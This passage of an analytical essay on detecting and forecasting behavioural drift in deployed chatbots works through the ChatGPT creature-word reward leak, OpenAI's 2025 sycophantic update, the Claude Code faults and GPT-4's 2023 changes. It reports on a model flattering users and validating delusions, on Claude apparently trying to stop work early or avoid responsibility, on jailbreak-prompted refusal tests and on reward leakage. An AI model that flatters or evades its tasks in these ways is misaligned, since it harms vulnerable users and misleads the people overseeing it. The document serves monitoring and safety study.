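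A safety team would instead treat such a retirement as a censored record, meaning one that ended before any failure. Survival analysis can use censored records, but its standard methods assume that the reason a unit was removed is unrelated to how close it was to failing. Developers may well break that assumption, because a model that starts to behave badly is likely to be replaced early. The survival curve would then leave out many of the failures it was meant to count, and models would seem to last longer than they do.

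The models must also be similar enough to compare. Simulated turbofan engines share a design and a small set of faults, whereas successive language models are few and differ in size, training, tools and users. Kundalia and Kavida suggest that a company with little history could compare similar past deployments or generate synthetic data. Synthetic data can help test the software, but it cannot show how real models decline because its author has to assume the pattern of decline. Comparing deployments is more plausible for a bank that runs 200 small fraud detectors, one for each region, all trained the same way, although a new kind of fraud could still hit every region in the same month.

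Some engineers object that AI models have no physical failure modes. Borth, Tiemann and Barbini (2026), in *Meets Expectations*, study self-driving cars, which contain both parts that wear physically and AI models that don't. Scratches on a camera lens only get worse until someone replaces it, and a formula with a starting level, a rate and an exponent describes how they build up. The AI that recognises pedestrians has no such formula. Its fitness depends on how well its training matches the streets, so it can fall when people start riding unicycles, and a software update can change it suddenly. Weather also affects the readings, so if a lens degrades while the season brings clearer days, the detection rate may stay level and hide the damage.

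Borth and colleagues compare the system's performance with what should be expected under current conditions. Their probabilistic network links rain, lens condition, image contrast, the recognition software and the detection rate. When detection is poor, they treat the camera or the weather as the likely cause if the images are also poor, and suspect the AI if the images are good. To forecast performance, they project the lens damage using its formula and adjust the weather for the coming season. For a new version of the AI, they replace that part of the network with figures from tests of the new version rather than extending a trend.

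Their method works around the missing failure mode by forecasting the physical part and retesting the rest. The Patriot case suggests that forecasting the AI part would require a reason to expect drift to continue at the same rate, though not necessarily a physical one. The Patriot's arithmetic gave as good a reason as physics would have. Most changes in a chatbot's behaviour come without such a reason, because users move on to new topics or a developer edits a prompt, and neither happens at a fixed rate. Repeated fine-tuning might be an exception, if each weekly round removed a similar share of the model's refusals. Its developer could then divide the remaining distance by the weekly loss, as the Army could have done, but would first have to measure that loss over several rounds and check that it stayed the same.

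## The spread of creature words in ChatGPT, 2025–2026

Between November 2025 and April 2026, successive versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins in more and more answers that had nothing to do with them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a single reward used in training. This behavioural drift has a known cause and was measured several times. It also offers a chance to see whether repeated training changes behaviour steadily enough to forecast the outcome.

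### From a verbal tic to an investigation

OpenAI first counted creature words in ChatGPT after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI examined its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not consider the prevalence especially alarming at the time, and it found the cause only months later.

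GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, some users complained that the word turned up in "almost every conversation". ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and OpenAI now broke the count down by that choice. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described a playful and wise mentor, produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. That works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4:

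| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that contained a creature word with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

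OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the instruction the day before OpenAI explained the matter.

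### How a word rides along with a reward

The loop that OpenAI describes has five steps:

1. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to practice tasks, a scoring system gives each answer a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. Here the score favoured a playful style.
2. Some of the playful answers happened to mention a goblin. The reward applied to the whole answer, so training strengthened the word together with the style.
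3. The model's next practice answers mentioned goblins more often, which gave the scoring system more of them to reward.
4. Developers reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the texts it is given.
5. A model trained on those examples produced the word even more readily, and its answers could go into the next collection.

Only the first three steps need the reward. The last two can carry the habit into a model that never had the Nerdy personality. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation added "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" to the list, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. OpenAI does not say how much of the rise in GPT-5.5 came from this data.

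The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it was rewarded, because all of ChatGPT's personalities share one set of weights. A personality is mostly a system prompt, so training under one prompt changes the weights the model uses under every other. OpenAI tracked creature words during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The absolute increases could still have been very different. If Nerdy responses went from 78 goblins per million to 156 while other responses went from one to two, the habit would have doubled everywhere but stayed just as concentrated in Nerdy responses.

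Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately produced the habit to see when it spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that all mentioned a goblin, using a different system prompt for each training run. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Across 120 trained models and four habits, including flattery and cheating on coding tests, a habit tended to spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal activations close to their state with no system prompt. The correlation between the distance from that state and how closely the habit stayed confined to the training prompt was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

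One result complicates OpenAI's account. Zhao and colleagues also trained under the opening sentence of the real Nerdy prompt, and the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt, where the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher than elsewhere. Whether the habit spread depended on the training history. Across three persona prompts, training under the persona alone gave a goblin rate of only 0.4% elsewhere. When the model had first learned the habit with no system prompt, the same persona training left that rate at 68.0%. The first round alone gave 46.4%, so the second added nearly 22 points, even though it had almost no effect outside the persona prompt when used by itself.

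This suggests the reuse of answers mattered a good deal at OpenAI. Once goblins had entered ordinary conversation through the fine-tuning data, further work on a playful personality could make them more frequent everywhere. The comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues trained on texts that always contained the word, whereas OpenAI's models picked it up from a reward. Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to penalise any change in the answers the model gives without a system prompt. This cut the goblin rate outside the training prompt from 39.4% to 4.5%, and the model kept the habit under that prompt.

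Their work also gives a reason to doubt that the Codex instruction is a cure. They trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests and then told it, in a system prompt, to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. An instruction in the harness can lower a count while much of the trained tendency remains, so a team that monitors only the finished product might mistake an improvement in its health indicator for a repair.

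### How soon a count would have raised an alarm

Detecting the rise needed little data by the standards of a popular chatbot. Suppose, as an invented baseline, that "goblin" appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses, so that a rise of 175% takes it to 2.75. A CUSUM, the running total that lets small shifts add up, can work on the log-likelihood ratio of each response, which measures how much better the higher rate explains that response than the lower one. A response with the word adds $\ln 2.75$, or about 1.01. A response without it subtracts about 0.000175. With $p_0 = 0.0001$ and $p_1 = 0.000275$, the average gain per response after the rise is

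$$D = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \approx 0.000103$$

The average run length of such a sum is at least $e^h$, where $h$ is the alarm limit. To get at most one false alarm per 100 million responses, the company sets $h = \ln(100{,}000{,}000) \approx 18.4$. The detection delay is then roughly $h/D$, or about 180,000 responses. By that point the word has appeared about 50 times, compared with 18 expected at the baseline rate. A service that produces a million responses a day would reach that point in under five hours.

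Watching many words at once costs surprisingly little. With 1,000 words, each may raise only one false alarm per 100 billion responses if the total is to stay the same. That lifts $h$ to 25.3, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the allowance, and the delay to about 245,000. Rarer words and smaller rises cost far more:

| Invented case | Alarm limit $h$ | Responses until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
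| One word, from 1 in 10,000, up 175% | 18.4 | 180,000 |
| The same, among 1,000 words | 25.3 | 245,000 |
| One word, from 1 in 10,000, up 52% | 18.4 | 1.6 million |
| One word, from 1 in 1 million, up 175% | 18.4 | 18 million |

The third row assumes a detector set for a rise of 52%. A detector set for 175% would probably miss "gremlin" for a very long time, because when the actual rise is below about 73%, responses without the word lower the sum faster than responses with the word raise it.

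Splitting the traffic by personality would have helped more than tuning the limit. Suppose that only the Nerdy responses had changed, by the 3,881% that PC Gamer gives, from the same invented baseline. The overall rate would roughly double, and a detector set for that change would need about 500,000 responses to raise an alarm. A separate sum for the Nerdy personality would raise one after about 1,700 Nerdy responses, which would arrive within the first 68,000 responses overall, and engineers would also know where to look. Splitting the traffic also helps engineers avoid mistaking a change in usage for a change in the model. If twice as many people had chosen Nerdy, total goblin mentions would have risen by about 66% with no change in the model.

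The figures also assume that responses are independent, which is optimistic. One user on the forum page of *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an April 2026 post, had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and described a thread with goblins at every other turn. Counting each conversation once would keep a thread like that from setting off the alarm by itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that longer responses give any word more chances to appear, so a release that only produces longer responses will seem to have acquired new habits.

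Small tests, by contrast, had almost no chance of detecting the trend. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, posted before OpenAI's explanation, put a few questions to five GPT versions, usually ten times each. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G, and never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. In two of the tests GPT-5.2 was the most inclined to say "goblin", though GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 used the word far more often in OpenAI's own traffic. The post wrongly took this result as evidence against a training artefact. At a rate of 2.75 in 10,000, it takes about 11,000 ordinary responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the word once. Asking directly for a creature also measures something different from the habit of bringing one up unprompted. Arena, a website where people compare models, had enough traffic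 to show the trend from outside OpenAI, and the same post reproduces Arena's statement that the creature words showed up there without any instruction to suppress them.

### Choosing the word in advance

All of this assumes someone is already counting "goblin", but OpenAI had no obvious reason to before November 2025. The first check included the word because one researcher happened to have noticed it.

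The alternative is to scan the whole vocabulary. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) searched millions of abstracts for words that had become more common than earlier years would predict. They used two measures, the difference between the new and expected frequencies, which suits common words, and their ratio, which suits rare ones. On the invented baseline, the difference for "goblin" is 0.0175 percentage points and the ratio is 2.75. A team that looked only at the difference would dismiss the increase, even if the ratio might have concerned them, which may partly explain why the prevalence did not seem alarming in November.

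Scanning will flag many real but unimportant changes in word use, because every release of a chatbot changes its style, partly on purpose. A stricter alarm limit doesn't solve this, because the changes are real, and somebody still has to go through them. Changes in the world set off more alarms. In the abstracts, nearly all the excess words of 2024 were about style, but nearly all those of the pandemic years were about content, such as "remdesivir". A popular fantasy game could similarly make ChatGPT mention goblins more often.

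Wu and colleagues propose to separate how often a pattern occurs from how often it occurs without good reason. For $N$ responses,

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i, \qquad U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i A_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if response $i$ contains the pattern and $A_i$ is 1 if a reader judges its use there unnecessary or inappropriate. "Frog" would score low on $U$ however often it occurred. A computer can calculate $I$ over all traffic, but $U$ needs readers, who would probably work from a sample. Wu and colleagues also advise finding candidate words in one sample and testing them in another, since among thousands of words some will look unusual in any single sample by chance.

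A good indicator can also become less useful. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites Geng and Trotta's finding that "delve", a word ChatGPT used to favour, became less frequent in abstracts after people had widely discussed it as a sign of machine writing, while less famous marker words kept rising in frequency. "Goblin" is now a less useful indicator too. OpenAI has filtered it from the training data, so a low count is weak evidence that no other reward is misfiring.

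In November, OpenAI had measured the rise in creature words and had to decide whether it mattered. The stronger reason to investigate was that nobody could explain the rise, though it was reasonable to dismiss it on grounds of harm, because a stray mention of a goblin hurts nobody. An unexplained habit that grows with a new release may come from a reward that has an effect its designers did not intend, and the next such reward may favour something more harmful. If OpenAI had investigated further then, it might have found the cause before GPT-5.5's training began.

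*The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that people noticed this side effect only because it appeared as a single noun, which a text search can find. Other rewards may change how often a model calls a tool, how confident it sounds or how it frames an ambiguous question. The post also guesses, without data, that such leakage is much more common than the visible cases. Its point about the noun is sound, since investigators first counted the word and then used it to sort answers into two groups and see which group the reward scored higher.

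Counting words can't detect deception, because a deceptive answer works by resembling an honest one and no particular word separates them. Flattery does have stock phrases, but Wu and colleagues stress that counting them measures surface language, while detecting flattery requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation deserved. A ban on "great question" could remove the phrase and leave the bad judgement in place. Making that comparison takes more work than counting phrases. To measure flattery in its Claude models, Anthropic ran about 4,000 automated investigations per model and scored them from 1 to 10. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. Each score depends on a judgement that can be mistaken or drift.

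### Was there a failure date to predict?

To forecast a failure date, OpenAI would have needed a failure threshold, but it had none, and any it chose would have been subjective. Suppose the rate started at one response in 10,000 and the threshold was one in ten, both invented figures, so that the rate had to grow a thousandfold. If every release multiplied the rate by 2.75, as GPT-5.1 did, it would cross the threshold at the seventh release. The default personality's growth between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 implies 14 steps of that size, and the Nerdy personality's implies two, while the rate was falling in the Efficient and Professional personalities. The Patriot's clock gained the same error every hour because its arithmetic stayed the same, whereas each ChatGPT release had different rewards, data and prompts, and so a different growth rate.

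The short-term trend would also have misled forecasters. Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and anyone extrapolating from that decline would have expected them to disappear. They then became more common than before in GPT-5.5, because its training had started while the cause was still present. Counts from live traffic could not have revealed this in advance because they only cover models that have already been released, so OpenAI would have had to search the next model's training data.

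Forecasting drift is more promising within a single training run, because the reward usually stays the same and developers can test the model as often as they like. OpenAI tracked mention rates during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. If it had chosen a limit beforehand, it could have tried extending those curves to estimate when the run would cross that limit, and inspected the reward before then.

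## Two product declines that internal tests missed: ChatGPT in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

In 2025, a change in ChatGPT's training rewards made it flatter its users. OpenAI had tested the new version before release and liked the results, but people noticed the flattery almost at once. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had declined before the company traced the trouble to three separate faults. Both companies later explained in some detail why their own checks had missed the problem.

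### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to soften the behaviour, and on Monday they began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

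The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had explained more briefly that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

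A small change in the mix of rewards can tip a model from one kind of answer to another. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the honest answer leads by

$$0.2(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.6w$$

which is positive when $w$ is below one third and negative above it. With ratings at 30% of the total, training favours the honest answer, and at 35% it favours the flattering one. Real training compares many answers that differ in many ways, so the change would be less abrupt. But a developer who raised the weight a little with each update could still see almost no flattery for several updates and then a lot of it.

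### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, in which the model answered fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and seemed to like it, while the rest kept the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users of the new version were more likely to come back to the chatbot each day. A health indicator based on approval or return visits would therefore have improved even as the model became more flattering.

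Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the good user results, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

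The testers were right, but the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Their unease deserved less weight if they had often felt the same about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI's account includes no figure for how often that happened.

OpenAI also had no launch test for flattery, which was a more obvious gap. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a flattery test in 2022, so one was clearly possible. By August 2025 OpenAI had its own. Its GPT-5 documentation reported scores of 0.052 for that system's main model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower means less flattery. In early A/B tests, flattery was 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users.

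In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler agrees that OpenAI should have had such tests, but he also asks what they would have shown. That depends partly on their design. Fortune (2025) reports that a sycophantic model may answer the same person differently after a subtle change of wording. A test that phrases each question only one way could therefore miss the problem.

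The rollback did not end the flattery, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A team that used this version as its baseline would have counted the rollback as a full recovery.

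Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT kept validating some users' delusions through the spring and summer, long after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

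### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three changes that made the product worse:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Sessions at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those on the default setting |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left idle for over an hour |
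| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new prompt |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and told users in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most of them kept the new default.

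The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can see why it made each edit. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed over a week to confirm the cause.

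The length limit was an instruction to Claude to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One bad result among many can be chance, but that is less likely when it appears with both models.

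The models' weights caused none of these faults. Anthropic had changed a setting, the handling of past reasoning and the system prompt, which are all parts of the harness. Software that called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) was unaffected. Users had less information about the cause. Opus 4.7 has new weights and came out on the same day as the length limit, so someone whose results got worse after switching to it could reasonably have blamed the model.

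Anthropic's account of the Claude Code case is about how well Claude wrote software, not whether it had become more willing to help with harmful requests. The case is still relevant to safety monitoring, because a careless edit to a system prompt could change what a model refuses just as suddenly.

In three of the four cases, the company noticed a change but failed to judge its effect correctly. Anthropic knew it had lowered the reasoning effort but misjudged how much users would mind. It also knew about the length limit, but its tests were too narrow to show the damage. OpenAI's testers sensed a change but did not establish that it was harmful. Only the bug went unnoticed when it was introduced.

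### Complaints that looked like noise

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a product receives 400 complaints in an average week, with a standard deviation of 60 because complaints come in bursts. A fault then affects 5% of users and triples their complaints from 20 a week to 60. The weekly total rises to 440, a shift of two thirds of a standard deviation. By the figures for the running sum with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a shift of that size would take between 10 and 38 weeks to set off an alarm, whereas Anthropic's longest fault lasted less than five weeks.

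Complaints can also rise when little is wrong. In autumn 2025, OpenAI received similar reports about Codex, its own coding tool, and assigned a team of engineers to them full time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation that found several small causes but no single large one. One was a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic therefore had some reason to doubt the complaints in March. However, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first implied users were largely to blame, which angered many of them.

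Outside measurements were no clearer. Nolan cites one security company's estimate that Claude's code quality had fallen by 47%, and another's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The second figure is poor evidence of a decline, because the much older Opus 4.1 introduced one in 51% of tasks on the same test. Complaints also depend on somebody watching the model work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who warned that in automated pipelines a drop in quality can go unnoticed until three tasks later.

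A regular benchmark is not affected by bursts of complaints, but its scores still vary by chance. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. If the model solves about half of them and the results are independent, the daily score has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 14 percentage points. Over the four days of the length limit, the margin would be 7 points, more than twice the size of a three-point drop. It would take just over three weeks of results to bring the margin below three points.

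### How sudden steps average into a slope

Anthropic writes that the three changes together looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", because each hit a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. A company that plots only an average can easily mistake such steps for a steady decline. Suppose a coding product has three user groups of equal size, and that separate faults reach them in weeks 2, 3 and 4. Each fault reduces the share of tasks that succeed from 90% to 75%:

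| Week | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The average falls by five points a week from week 1 to week 4, so the decline looks gradual. With a failure threshold of 60%, an engineer who extended the line in week 4 would wrongly predict failure in week 7. The average stays at 75% because every group has already been affected. The columns for the separate groups show three abrupt drops, and engineers can use the date of each drop to identify which release to inspect.

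Splitting the data also makes the evidence stronger, even though each group supplies fewer observations. Say the company records $N$ tasks a week, a share $s$ of them from the affected group, and a fault lowers that group's success rate by $\Delta$. The overall rate falls by only $s\Delta$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single result, the two shifts, measured in units of their own noise, are

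$$z_{\text{all}} = \frac{s\Delta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}, \qquad z_{\text{group}} = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{sN}}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{z_{\text{group}}}{z_{\text{all}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}$$

With 900 tasks a week, a fault in Group A shifts the overall average by 5 standard deviations and the group's own average by 8.7. If a fault affects 1% of the traffic, measuring that 1% separately makes the shift ten times larger in standard deviations. The company has to watch more series and set a stricter alarm limit for each, but the limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of series, as with the creature words.

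A single fault can also look like a gradual decline if it reaches users in stages. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains an analysis, written by Claude from the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, of a change that hid the model's reasoning from view. The share of reasoning passages hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 24.7% on the 7th, 58.4% on the 8th and over 99% by the 11th. If a harmful change spread on the same schedule and cut the success rate from 90% to 70% wherever it arrived, the average would fall from 89.7% to 85.1%, then 78.3% and about 70%. Splitting the same data by version would show a steady 90% without the change and a steady 70% with it.

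The main result of benvanik's analysis also looks like a gradual decline. Claude read fewer and fewer files for each one it edited, with the weekly ratio falling from 21.8 at the end of January to 6.3, 5.2 and 2.8 in the next three weeks, and to 1.6 by the end of March. InfoQ finds that the reported symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes. The timing fits less well, because most of the fall came before the first of those causes, on 4 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, pointed to an earlier change, made on 9 February, that let Opus 4.6 determine how long to think.

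The work had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to more than five, spread over ten projects, by early March. The first week's ratio is also based on only three days of records. The analysis also reports that a script caught Claude trying to stop work early or avoid responsibility 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so it may have caught nothing earlier only because it did not exist yet.

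Engineers can recover the steps only if they have recorded the right label. Splitting Claude Code's traffic by software version would have shown the caching bug only faintly, because many sessions on the faulty version were never idle for an hour and so were unaffected. If 10% of the version's sessions had been idle that long, a 15-point fall in those sessions would have lowered its average by 1.5 points. The Codex team did not know which label mattered, so it trained models to relate the rate at which users came back each hour to many labels at once, including software version, operating system, hardware and subscription plan. Using these models and direct tests, the team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse and removed it.

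Some gradual declines in quality are real. Codex summarises a long conversation when it fills the context window, and the team found that results got worse with each summary in a session. The share of sessions with summaries was rising over time, so average quality could decline gradually with no new fault in the model or the software. Grouping sessions by number of summaries would show roughly constant quality within each group and a growing share of sessions in the groups with worse results.

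### Better tests and slower releases

Wider testing would have prevented some of this. A sycophancy test was feasible before April 2025, and Anthropic found the 3% drop as soon as it ran the broader set of tests. Opus 4.7 also found the caching bug from the code alone when Anthropic supplied the related repositories, though Opus 4.6 did not. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. Anthropic promised to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

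But companies tend to write such tests after a failure, and the next fault may be of another kind. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers. One affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests in more places, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Half a year later, its tests still missed the Claude Code faults, because they lay in the product's harness and one of them appeared only in sessions left idle.

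Monitoring live data could not have given advance notice of these faults. The Claude Code bug did not exist before 26 March, so earlier sessions contained no trace of it. The flattery is a partial exception, since the emails of March 2025 preceded the April update by several weeks. But those emails were a sign that an earlier version already had the problem, and OpenAI could not have predicted from that version how much worse the next would be.

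A company can limit how many people a sudden fault reaches by rolling out each change gradually, starting with a small share of users and extending it only if their results hold up. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, along with soak periods, which keep a change in limited use for a set time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the flattering update to all of them within two days. A first stage of 1% would have reached at most five million users in a week.

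A gradual rollout also reduces the number of complaints, which were the signal that alerted both companies. Suppose a million people use a product every day and one in a thousand complains, making 1,000 complaints a day. If a bad update doubles the rate among those who have it, complaints rise to 2,000 when everyone has the update, but only to 1,010 when 1% do, which nobody would notice. To detect the problem, the company has to count complaints from those 10,000 people separately. Their complaints would rise from 10 to 20 a day, an increase of about three standard deviations. The company also has to choose these people at random. OpenAI's plan for an extra "alpha" phase relies on volunteers, whose comments may be useful but who probably differ from other users.

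OpenAI's A/B test was already a limited release of this kind, and it failed because the company was measuring approval. A rollout stops a harmful change only if some indicator responds to the harm. For rare harms, even a good indicator may not be enough. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or seven people in a first stage of 10,000. If an update raised that number by a tenth, the company could not detect the increase at that stage. It would need a much larger group or a much longer soak period, exposing more people to the harm in the meantime.

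## Checking from outside whether a served model has changed

OpenAI and Anthropic traced declines in their products using release records, logs and internal tests. Customers have none of these, and can only send a model text and compare its replies with earlier ones. Researchers have tracked commercial models this way since 2023, first with ordinary test questions and later with statistical checks that can cost as little as 14 cents a year.

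### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions at the time, under separate labels. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52% | 10% |
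| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a "jailbreak", a story meant to get around refusals | 78% | 31% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its score on the primes rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, and it answered 8% of the sensitive questions in June, up from 2%.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that the study's first version did not show that GPT-4 was getting worse, although many readers had taken it as proof. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt). Fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal while leaving capability mostly unchanged.

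Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was the test on prime numbers. The first version of the study asked only about primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that both versions of the model were guessing instead of doing the arithmetic. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

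Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revised version, the source of the figures above, and still found a large drop. But their composites were easier to recognise, because they were drawn from all those in the range, while Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30. In the revised test, GPT-4 recognised about 70% of the composites in March. About two thirds of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, so a model could have come close to that score by checking the last digit and guessing "prime" for the rest.

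GPT-4's behaviour had still changed by June. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but it had stopped doing so, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters in March to four. Asking for steps had raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made practically no difference in June.

The drop in working code came from formatting. The June version put marks around its code that display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the code had improved even though the indicator fell by four fifths. The formatting still caused a real failure for any customer whose software ran the model's code directly.

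Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but objected to calling this a decline. On the sensitive questions, the change was arguably an improvement.

### One name, two sets of behaviour

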